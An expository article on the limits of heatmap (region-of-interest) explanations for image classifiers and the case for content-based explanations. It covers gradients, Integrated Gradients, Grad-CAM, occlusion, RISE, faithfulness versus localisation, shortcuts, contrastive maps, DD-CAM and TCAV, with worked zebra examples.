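# Limits of region-of-interest explanations for vision models and the case for content-based explanations

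## Where a model looked and what it used

An image classifier is a program that assigns a category to a picture. It receives the picture as a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for colour and brightness. A stack of layers transforms these numbers, each layer computing a new set from the previous one. Researchers call the numbers at an inner layer the *activations* for that picture. The last layer computes one score for each class, such as "zebra", "horse" or "shovel", and the program outputs the class with the highest score. The rules that lead from pixels to scores come from training rather than from an engineer. Training adjusts the parameters, the internal numbers that determine what each layer computes, until the outputs agree with the labels on a large collection of example pictures.

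*Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) gives two reasons why such a network is hard to understand afterwards. Its layers define long computations that are difficult to follow, and its inputs are single pixels, which mean little on their own. A formula that estimates the risk of heart disease from age and blood pressure is easier to discuss, because a doctor knows what those inputs mean. The size of vision networks adds to the difficulty. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) counts 60,000 parameters in a network from 1998 and almost 43 million in one from 2016.

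A *vision-language model* takes a picture and text as input and answers in text, so a person can ask it which animal a photograph shows and why. The name also covers models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits a picture. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), models had to classify a picture and justify the answer in a set format, such as a sentence of free prose, a short list of visible features, or if-then rules. The justification is another output of the network, so even though it is in English, it is not necessarily a record of how the network chose the class.

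Explanations of image models are usually *post-hoc*, meaning they are computed after training and leave the model unchanged. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with intrinsic methods, where the explanation is part of the model's own computation. The most common post-hoc explanation is the *heatmap*, also called a saliency map or attribution map. It assigns each pixel or region a number for its importance to one class score and shows the numbers as colours over the image. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists it as the most prevalent way of marking the parts of an image that mattered. A heatmap is a *region-of-interest explanation*, meaning it only identifies places in the image.

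### The zebra's flank

Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra on grassland, and the heatmap highlights the flank. This is useful because grassland appears behind many photographed zebras and might have served as a cue, but it stays dark on this map. However, the flank has stripes, is black and white, and forms part of the outline of a horse-like body, and the map does not show which of these features the classifier used. Three classifiers could produce much the same heatmap on this photograph even if one responded to stripes, another to black beside white in any arrangement, and the third to the line of the back and belly. On other pictures, the stripe classifier might output "zebra" for a striped deckchair, the colour classifier for a Friesian cow, and the outline classifier for a horse.

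Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* that a highlighted region can contain several attributes, and the highlight does not show which of them matters, whether its presence or absence counted, or how the attributes combine.

Heatmaps of real models can also show where a model looked without showing what it used there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a heatmap for a network that had labelled a bird "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The map peaked on the head, above all on the black eye and a red stripe, which left open whether the colour or the shape of these parts had counted. Such maps almost always pointed to the head or upper body, whatever the bird, so the location hardly distinguished one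 prediction from another. In another example, a model that estimates age put three people in three different age groups, and the heatmap marked the eye region each time. Achtibat and colleagues then split the heatmap into separate maps for individual channels inside the network and looked at the pictures for which each channel mattered most. On their reading, large irides and round eyes had counted for the youngest person, a more visible white of the eye for the middle one, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest.

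Explaining why a model labelled an image "zebra" involves three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is *where* the evidence lies, such as on the flank, the legs or the grass. The second is *what* the evidence is, such as stripes, colours or an outline. The third is what would happen *if* the evidence were different, for example whether the output would still be "zebra" if the same animal had a plain grey hide. Answering the third question requires an *intervention*, which means changing one thing on purpose and measuring the effect on the output.

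Some heatmaps already rest on interventions, computed by covering each patch of the picture in turn and recording how far the class score falls. However, covering the flank removes stripes, colours and outline at once. Separating their effects would require repainting the stripes in brown and cream, or putting the striped hide on an animal of another shape. Even with such edits it is hard to change only one property, because erasing the stripes also removes the contrast between black and white. Tokas and Nair (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, try to test individual properties. A user names a *concept*, a visual property that people recognise across pictures. Their method finds pictures that contain it, masks the region where it appears, and measures the change in the model's output. This provides some evidence on all three questions, although masking the stripes also masks the flank.

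The evidence for a classification also depends on the comparison being made. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separate "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?", and note that researchers have no consensus on what heatmaps are for. A zebra's stripes distinguish it from a horse, but its legs and head distinguish it from a deckchair. A score for "horse" may even depend on the absence of stripes, and a photograph of a horse has no spot where a heatmap could highlight that absence. *What is Missing?* (2026) proposes computing the map for a class on pictures of other classes as well. A map for "horse" on a zebra photograph could then show the stripes counting against that class.

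### Content-based explanations

A *content-based explanation* names or shows the visual property that drove the output. The label is not a settled one. Much of the literature speaks of "where" against "what", as *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does in its complaint that heatmaps reveal where a model is looking but not what it has observed. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, sort methods by the question a user might ask, with one group for where the model looks, one for what it is "thinking" and one for which case the picture resembles. (Looking and thinking are figures of speech. A classifier processes every pixel, and a dark area on a heatmap is one to which the method assigned little importance.)

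Other authors classify explanations by form. *Concept-based* explanations score named properties such as "striped". *Counterfactual* explanations show a copy of the picture, edited as little as possible to get a different output. *Textual* explanations are sentences or phrases. Classifications differ between accounts. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) classifies counterfactuals as example-based explanations, while Mirhaji and colleagues group them with contrastive methods. An explanation can also give both content and location, since many concept methods draw a map for each concept.

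*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of what content adds to a heatmap. A standard network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Alongside the heatmap, Fel and colleagues show the two most influential concepts, which they named "dirt" and "ski pants", and where each appears in the image. These concepts make the mistake understandable, because pictures of shovels often contain dirt or people in ski clothes clearing a driveway.

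However, an explanation that names a property can describe the image without describing how the model made its decision. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes an earlier method that explained the output "person" with background features, including the shape of a sedan. Mirhaji and colleagues match a classifier's output to rules written by experts, such as a green head and thorax for one kind of bee, but they state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's own decision process. The rule explains in the experts' vocabulary why the label would be correct, which is useful to someone studying bees but less useful to someone who wants to know what the network does.

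### Faithfulness, localisation and shortcuts

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, whatever people think of the explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines it strictly for heatmaps, which should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Researchers often test this by deletion, removing pixels from most to least important according to the map and recording how fast the class score falls. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language models, contrasts faithfulness with *plausibility*, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce convincing reasons, with no guarantee that the model used them.

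*Localisation* is how well a heatmap overlaps the region a human expert marked. Its simplest measure, the pointing game, is the share of pictures in which the map's highest point falls inside that region.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as snow for "husky". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world.

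If the zebra classifier relies on the grass, a faithful heatmap highlights the grass and gets a localisation score close to zero against the outline of the animal, even though it correctly shows the model's mistake. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes more generally that tests of agreement with human knowledge are unfair to faithful explanations of models that work in odd ways. A heatmap can also score well without depending on a model. Photographers tend to put the animal in the middle, so a blob at the centre of every picture will do well on localisation.

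*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) found that when the finding was an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position satisfied the overlap criterion every time. Qiu also built a new map by multiplying the classifier's heatmap by a map of how unusual each patch looks compared with other X-rays. The new map scored higher on overlap than two standard heatmaps, at least under a loose criterion, but it was the least faithful of the three to the classifier, as one would expect when part of its content does not come from the classifier.

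In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort 3,064 brain MRI slices into three tumour types. They then trained it again with an extra objective that rewards heatmaps for moving with the picture under flips and crops. The heatmap's peak now fell inside the tumour in 36 per cent of pictures, up from 27, but the heatmaps did not become consistently more faithful. Faithfulness scores improved from 0.73 to 0.78 on a test that restores pixels in the heatmap's order, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 on the deletion test (where lower is better), and stayed at 0.57 on a test that removes whole regions. The experiment used one dataset, one kind of network and one random seed, so the small differences mean little individually.

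The same scans show that a poor localisation score is hard to interpret. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94 per cent accurate, yet the heatmap's peak fell inside the tumour less than 13 per cent of the time. The heatmap may have misrepresented what the networks used, or it may have accurately shown that they used something other than the tumour. The second explanation is plausible because earlier researchers had predicted the tumour type in this collection from information outside the tumour.

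Some shortcuts have no particular location in an image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of AI-generated photographs for an online marketplace, and it scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In their data, the real photographs were in one file format and the generated ones in another. When they re-encoded the generated pictures into the format of the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254, so most of the success had come from traces of the format. Because such traces run through the entire frame, showing where the detector looked is not useful, but a content-based explanation can simply name the file format as what it used.

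### Four views

One view is that heatmaps are adequate for limited jobs, especially catching models that rely on the wrong part of the picture. In a worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to rely on a small marker in the corner. On marked pictures, the peaks of two kinds of heatmap fell on the marker 96 and 100 per cent of the time. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) want explanations to answer "what" as well as "where", but agree that heatmaps help developers notice such errors.

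Achtibat and colleagues, like Fel and colleagues, argue that heatmaps need added content. They keep the trained network and the heatmap, and link each part of the map to the property the network used there.

Others would build models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining finished networks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this position prominent with her case against post-hoc explanation. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) similarly argues that post-hoc methods cannot stop a network from learning shortcuts because they do not affect training.

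Sceptics of both heatmaps and content-based explanations argue that neither replaces direct testing of the model. Innani and colleagues report that 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed ground truth, performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues themselves think explanations are not always required but contribute strongly to trust, especially early on and when the stakes are high.

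### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof can show that no importance score with certain properties can answer a given question for every model in some class. The result holds whenever its assumptions do, but it does not show how often such scores fail on networks in actual use.

Researchers can also make a model rely on a known feature, such as a marker in the corner of the image, and check whether an explanation recovers it. This is one of the most direct tests of faithfulness, but a planted marker is usually simpler than the features a network learns from ordinary photographs, so a method that recovers the marker may not recover those features.

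Experiments with people measure whether seeing an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs better, notice its errors sooner or learn the task faster. They can show that a faithful explanation doesn't help its reader, but they can't establish that an explanation is faithful, because people may find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong about the model.

Audits of medical imaging models deal with networks for clinical use, where nobody planted the shortcuts, so auditors don't know in advance which ones a model uses. They need other evidence to confirm what a heatmap or concept score suggests, for instance from editing the scans or running the model on patients from another hospital.

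## How heatmaps are computed and what they leave out

Researchers mainly compute heatmaps by differentiating the class score with respect to the pixels, combining the activations of a late layer into a coarse map, or covering parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. Each method's steps determine what information the map leaves out.

### Gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score rises when the pixel's value rises slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel, so gradient maps take little computation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain the appeal of gradients by comparison with linear models. People who debug a linear model multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what that feature contributed. A deep network has no fixed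 coefficients, but the gradient at a given picture can stand in for them, and the gradient times the pixel value then serves as the pixel's contribution.

Gradients can miss important inputs where the score has levelled off. Take a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would drop to 0 if the input were 0. Similarly, when a classifier is already certain of "zebra", the gradient can give the stripes little credit because a slight change to any one stripe pixel hardly moves the score.

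Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient on the way from an uninformative picture to the actual one. The user chooses a baseline picture x′, usually a black image, and the program fades it into the real picture x in a straight line. At each stage it computes the gradient of the output F. The credit for pixel i is the average of these gradients, times the total change in the pixel:

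creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. For the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the total change in the input, 2, gives a credit of 1, which equals the rise in the output. For any number of pixels, the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

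Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justified Integrated Gradients with axioms, properties they required of an attribution method, because they could think of no experiment that would distinguish errors in the method from errors in the model or artefacts of altering the image. Others have since found counterexamples to the original claims that these axioms single out Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of axioms that single it out within a class of methods.

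Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, whose baselines are both 0 and whose actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs on in every possible order, averages the effects, and gives each input half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective. They also concede that attributions don't address interactions between features. In this example, neither set of credits shows that the output depended on having both inputs at once.

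The heatmap also depends on the baseline. The formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline value, which is zero when both are black. The blackest stripes of a zebra would therefore get almost no credit with a black baseline, however much the network relied on them, and the same would happen to the white stripes with a white baseline.

### Grad-CAM

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Each layer outputs a stack of *channels*, also called feature maps. A channel is a small grid, say 14 by 14 cells, and the number in each cell measures how strongly one learned pattern occurs in the corresponding part of the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which usually works on the last convolutional layer. That layer's channels tend to respond to object parts rather than edges, and they still preserve location, which later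 layers lose.

The computation starts from the class score y, taken before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The program computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every channel. It then averages these gradients over the Z cells of each channel k, which gives that channel a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at cell (i, j). Next, the program multiplies every channel by its weight, adds the channels together cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

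map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because cells that lower the score for "cat" probably belong to something else, such as a dog. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object.

One test of faithfulness compared the maps with the effect of masking patches in 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of three earlier methods but far from 1. The two procedures agree on roughly where the evidence is but differ a good deal on the details.

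Selvaraju and colleagues also noticed that heatmaps reveal little about content. When a network labelled an animal "tiger cat", Grad-CAM found the cat easily, but the coarse map did not make clear why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They therefore multiplied the map by a fine-grained gradient picture, which made stripes, pointed ears and eyes visible. These details help a reader guess the reason. However, the fine-grained picture looks nearly the same for "cat" and "dog", so the class-specific part of the combined image still comes from the coarse map. Researchers who randomised network weights also found that some gradient pictures depend more on the network's architecture than on its training.

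Even a coarse map can start a useful investigation. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same source but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mislabelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90 per cent. The maps showed only locations, and the researchers inferred gender from what they already knew about faces and hair. The check on the data and the retraining supported their guess, but neither shows whether the network had used hair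 length, facial shape or something else.

### Covering parts of the picture

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a small dog and a ball, the network predicted "pomeranian" at most positions, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. This intervention measures how a region affects the output, which a strong activation does not show. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel changed the probability of the correct class most.

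A single square cannot reveal much about regions that matter together. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covers many places at once, at random. The program generates N masks, multiplies the picture by each one, and runs the classifier on every result. The importance of a pixel is then roughly the average score over the pictures in which it stayed visible:

S(p) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σₙ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) Mₙ(p)

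RISE scores each pixel by hiding random parts of the picture many times and adding up the class scores from the copies in which that pixel is visible. It then corrects for how often the masks leave a pixel visible. Each mask starts as a small random grid, which RISE enlarges with soft edges and shifts by a random amount. It doesn't mask pixels independently because that would allow far too many possible masks, and tiny scattered changes can change a classifier's output. RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a model whose internals are secret.

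Petsiuk and colleagues applied their heatmap method, RISE, to a photograph of several sheep in which a standard network had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" peaked on the one black sheep, and they suggested that black sheep might have been scarce in the training data. That is a sensible hypothesis, but the map showed only which region mattered, and people identified the colour by looking at the sheep.

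### What to put in the hole

Covering a region means replacing it with another visual pattern. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that when a program reveals an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas, the classifier may output "balloon". Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves enough information for a good classifier to fill in a small missing area. In their tests, they therefore used a blurred canvas when adding pixels and a constant colour when removing them.

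Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence remains after an object is removed from a picture in different ways. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, cut out the bird and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier that had been right about 92.3 per cent of the original pictures still gave the correct species for 26.4 per cent after blurring and 13.3 per cent after greying, probably because the silhouette remained. It was right about 8.9 per cent after inpainting, where a generative model paints in a plausible background, and 4.4 per cent after filling with random noise. Inpainting's advantage is therefore that it removes the evidence thoroughly while keeping the picture similar to the training data.

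Unnatural fills can also have their own effect on the classifier. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When grey covered the background instead and the car stayed visible, the probability fell to 0.003. Taken at face value, the second result would mean that the background mattered far more than the car. They also examined LIME, a method that greys out random segments of a picture and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. The classifier labelled about a fifth of these greyed pictures "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), whatever the original photograph showed. A heatmap made from such scores partly reflects how the classifier reacts to grey patches.

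Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, had earlier proposed to average over everything that could plausibly have been in the hole. Let r be the hidden region, x₋ᵣ the rest of the picture and c the class. The quantity they want is

p(c | x₋ᵣ) = E[ p(c | x₋ᵣ, xᵣ) ], with xᵣ drawn from what is likely given x₋ᵣ

A generative model supplies the samples of xᵣ. The program then searches for a mask that marks either the smallest region whose replacement destroys the score or the smallest region that keeps the score high when the program replaces everything else. Chang and colleagues preferred to preserve the score, because there are many accidental ways to make a picture look less like one of a thousand classes and far fewer to make it look more like that class.

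Chang and colleagues tested their method on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One test crops each picture to the box around the highlighted pixels and gives a lower, better score when the crop is small and the classifier still labels it confidently. The maps scored −0.021, against 0.433 for Grad-CAM and 0.392 for boxes that people had drawn around the object. But the maps did badly at locating the object, with an error of 57.0 per cent, against 46.9 per cent for a fixed-size box in the middle of every picture. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the maps marking only a few decisive pixels, which are sometimes in the surroundings, such as the net around a fish.

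Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its generative model. Agarwal and Nguyen found that when the inpainter had to fill in the whole background around a bird to preserve the score, a task it was not trained for, it added feathers and beaks to the background. They had it replace the object instead. Adding the inpainter to three existing methods improved all three on the deletion test. Their best version scored 0.131 on ImageNet, against 0.153 without the inpainter and 0.164 for Chang and colleagues' method (lower is better). Its localisation error fell only slightly, from 24.40 to 24.03 per cent. The maps also became more stable, but they still changed with settings that ought not to matter, such as patch size.

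Inpainting is therefore a better test of whether the flank mattered, but it doesn't show which property of the flank mattered, because a realistic patch of grassland still removes them all at once. David Duvenaud, who developed the method with Chang and colleagues, acknowledged this in slides for a talk, where the first conceptual limitation listed is "Parts of images are a blunt tool for explanation". He suggested looking for answers in terms of higher-level variables. His example of an explanation in the slides involves colour as well as a region: part of a scan suggests cancer, but would not if it had been the usual colour.

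### Two networks, one heatmap

A small calculation shows where a heatmap loses information about content. The example network's last convolutional layer has two channels, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to the outline of a horse-like body. At the flank in a photograph of a zebra, the stripes channel has activation 1 and the outline channel has activation 2. All other activations are 0. The score for "zebra" is a weighted sum of the activations over both channels and all cells.

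Network A has a weight of 2 for stripes and 1 for outline, so its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Network B has a weight of 0 for stripes and 2 for outline, so its score is 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4. In such a simple network, the gradient of the score with respect to any cell is the weight of its channel. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore (2, 1) for A and (0, 2) for B, and both maps show 4 at the flank and 0 elsewhere. Covering the flank sets both activations to 0 and lowers each network's score by 4. Random masks that either hide or show the whole flank cannot distinguish the networks either, because both get the same score on every masked picture.

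Suppose somebody repaints the animal plain grey, so that only the stripes activation falls to 0. Network A's score drops to 2, while network B's stays at 4. A third network, C, could treat stripes as evidence against "zebra", with a weight of −2 for stripes and 3 for outline. It would also score 4 on the original image, but its score would rise to 6 without the stripes.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
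|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (stripes, outline) | 2, 1 | 0, 2 | −2, 3 |
| Contributions to the score (stripes, outline) | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | −2, 6 |
| Score for "zebra" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM value at the flank | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Points lost when the flank is covered | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score with only the stripes removed | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The networks differ in the second row of figures. Grad-CAM computes these figures but discards them when it sums over channels. Occlusion never computes them, because it changes both channels together.

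The example favours the critics in one respect, because it places both properties in the same cell. In a fine-grained pixel map, the outline might depend on pixels along the animal's edge and the stripes on pixels inside it. Integrated Gradients could then produce different maps for A and B, and a careful reader might work out why. But finer resolution would not separate the stripes from the colours black and white, which occupy exactly the same pixels.

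### Relations between regions

Some labels depend on how objects relate to one another. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position paper*, illustrate this with two pictures of the same two triangles at different angles, which a model correctly puts into different classes. A heatmap would highlight both triangles in both pictures. Naming the highlighted content wouldn't help much, because the explanation would be "two triangles" each time. Tomaszewska and Biecek therefore call for a move from "where" to "how", meaning explanations of how objects relate in space. They intend this as a step beyond the move from "where" to "what" that Achtibat and colleagues had proposed.

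The same objects can call for different labels depending on how they are related. A stethoscope around someone's neck suggests a doctor, while one that only touches a person's chest suggests a patient. If a railway engine is between a tunnel and a carriage, the train is entering the tunnel, and if the carriage is between the engine and the tunnel, the train is leaving. In pathology, it matters whether lesions are clustered or spread out.

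Tomaszewska and Biecek also trained two kinds of network on tasks of this sort and applied five heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME. One task was to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle in photographs taken from a car. For a picture the model got right, LIME highlighted the nearest vehicle, but the map did not show that the vehicle's distance was what mattered. They note that a model that distinguishes cars from planes could produce the same map. They show only a handful of pictures and judge the maps by eye, so the experiment illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. Content-based explanations have the same problem unless their vocabulary includes relations. Tomaszewska and Biecek found few attempts to include them, one of which combines LIME with a program that learns logical rules about the relative positions of segments of the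 picture.

### Names for the highlighted places

Defenders of heatmaps have tried to add the missing information back. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) addresses the problem that nobody can inspect thousands of maps by hand. It introduces Segment Attribution Tables, which use a separate segmentation model to find and name parts of a picture, such as "eyes" or "hooves". The method averages the heatmap's values over each part's pixels, then averages the results, or their ranks, over many pictures to produce a table of the parts that mattered most for a class.

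In the main test, networks were trained to tell horses from zebras after a watermark was added to a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. Because the corner varied, summarising importance by position would have scattered the watermark's importance across the image, but summarising it by named feature put it in one row of a table. In one such table the watermark had an average importance of 0.0135, ahead of the mane at 0.0051 and the hooves at 0.0013. The watermark stood out clearly once 15 per cent of the zebra training pictures carried one. Ordinary accuracy tests were less sensitive. Even at 25 per cent, accuracy on marked and unmarked test pictures differed by only 3.6 points. The gap reached 50 points in the extreme case, where the network relied on the watermark alone.

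The names, however, come from the segmentation model, not the classifier, so they only tell the reader what a person would call each region. If the table listed "body" for zebras, networks A and B would still be indistinguishable, and a segment called "stripes" would cover much the same pixels and receive much the same credit. The tables also use the absolute value of each average, so a part that counted against the class can rank as high as one that counted for it. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that wrong labels and undetected parts make the tables less useful. An expert must also propose the right parts, and in the watermark test "watermark" was on the list from the start.

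### The class it might have been

An ordinary heatmap for one class also doesn't show which other class the model is distinguishing it from. In Tomaszewska and Biecek's example, a model that only has to separate rollerblades from shoes can rely on the wheels, but a model that separates rollerblades from cats may well use both the shoe and the wheels.

Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident of the class, such as the dog in a picture where the class is "cat". Contrastive maps compare the class with a specific rival, and the simplest version explains the difference between the two class scores. Suppose that networks A and B both compute a score for "horse" with a weight of 0 for stripes and 1.5 for outline, which gives 3 for the zebra photograph. "Zebra" then beats "horse" by 1 point in both.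 In A, the stripes contribute +2 to this margin and the outline −1, because the outline adds more to the horse score than to the zebra score. In B, the stripes contribute nothing and the outline contributes +1. The contrastive map has to add these contributions, so it shows 1 at the flank for both networks, even though A would classify the repainted grey animal as a horse and B would still classify it as a zebra.

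Elisha and colleagues tested whether contrastive maps mark the right places by blacking out the highlighted pixels and measuring how the gap between the two classes changed. On ImageNet with a standard network, the best method scored 25.07, a contrastive Grad-CAM 22.64 and Integrated Gradients 13.48 (higher is better). The ranking was much the same on other networks and datasets, though three of the four researchers had helped to develop the winning method. They suggest that a map for the choice between a husky and a Shih-tzu might highlight fur texture. The map would only highlight where the fur is, and the reader would infer texture from knowing the other breed. Knowing the other breed narrows the possibilities, since features the two breeds share cannot explain the choice. This may be enough for breeds that differ in one visible respect at that spot, but huskies and Shih-tzus differ in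 coat colour, length and texture.

### The least that suffices

Another complaint about Grad-CAM is that it adds up every channel, including many that make no difference to the decision. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of units that is enough on its own to preserve the predicted class. The units are channels in a convolutional network and patches in a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and passes information between them.

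The method adapts a technique that programmers use to find which part of an input makes a program crash. It splits the units into halves, sets one half to zero and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. If it does, that half is unnecessary and the search continues with the rest. If both halves are needed, the search tries smaller groups. It stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the prediction. With eight units of which only 2 and 4 are needed, it discards 5 to 8, then 1, then 3. The result may not be the smallest possible set, and when several sets would preserve the prediction, the method reports only one.

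Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven variants of Grad-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and eight networks. DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 comparisons, although some of the measures give higher scores to compact maps, which the method produces by design. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its maps had an overlap of 0.263 with boxes drawn by radiologists, against 0.181 for the best competitor and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. This is an improvement in localisation but, as with Qiu's X-ray maps, it does not establish whether the network relied on the highlighted region.

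For the zebra, this search does find the difference between the two networks. If it removes the stripes channel from A, "horse" wins by 3 to 2, so it keeps the stripes. If it removes the outline channel, "zebra" wins by 2 to 0, so it drops the outline. In B it drops the stripes and keeps the outline. But the last step of DD-CAM weights the surviving channels, adds them and rescales the sum to the range 0 to 1, so both networks get the same map, with 1 at the flank and 0 everywhere else. Khadka and colleagues could report the list of channels instead of the sum. In a vision transformer, the list would again contain only places. In a convolutional network, the channels have no names like "stripes", so somebody would first have to find out which visual property each one responds to.

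## Finding the concepts a trained model uses

A network's channels aren't labeled with the visual properties they respond to, so a content-based explanation has to show that a pattern of activations corresponds to a property, such as "striped", and that the pattern affects the class score. The evidence for the first is usually a correlation between the strength of the pattern and the presence of the property in the image. The second can be tested by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the score. Post-hoc methods differ in how they find the patterns, and a method can establish one of these connections without the other.

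### Concepts that the user supplies

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters for a class such as "zebra". The user supplies a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The concept need not be among the classes or labels the network learned from.

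The program runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations at one layer. Each picture becomes a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The *concept vector* v is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped side.

Next, the program takes pictures of zebras and computes how the zebra score would respond to a tiny step along v. If a(x) stands for the activations of picture x, and h for the part of the network that turns them into the class score, this sensitivity is

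S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity S(x) is positive. Suppose the layer had only two activations and v were (0.6, 0.8). A picture whose score has gradient (3, −1) has a sensitivity of 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so it counts. A picture whose score has gradient (1, −2) has a sensitivity of 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1, so it does not. If three of every four zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.75.

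The user sees a bar chart with one bar for each concept at each layer. The chart describes the class as a whole and doesn't show where a concept appears in any picture. The score counts only the sign of each effect, not its size, so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly in every picture gets 1, while one that raises it a lot in only half of them gets 0.5.

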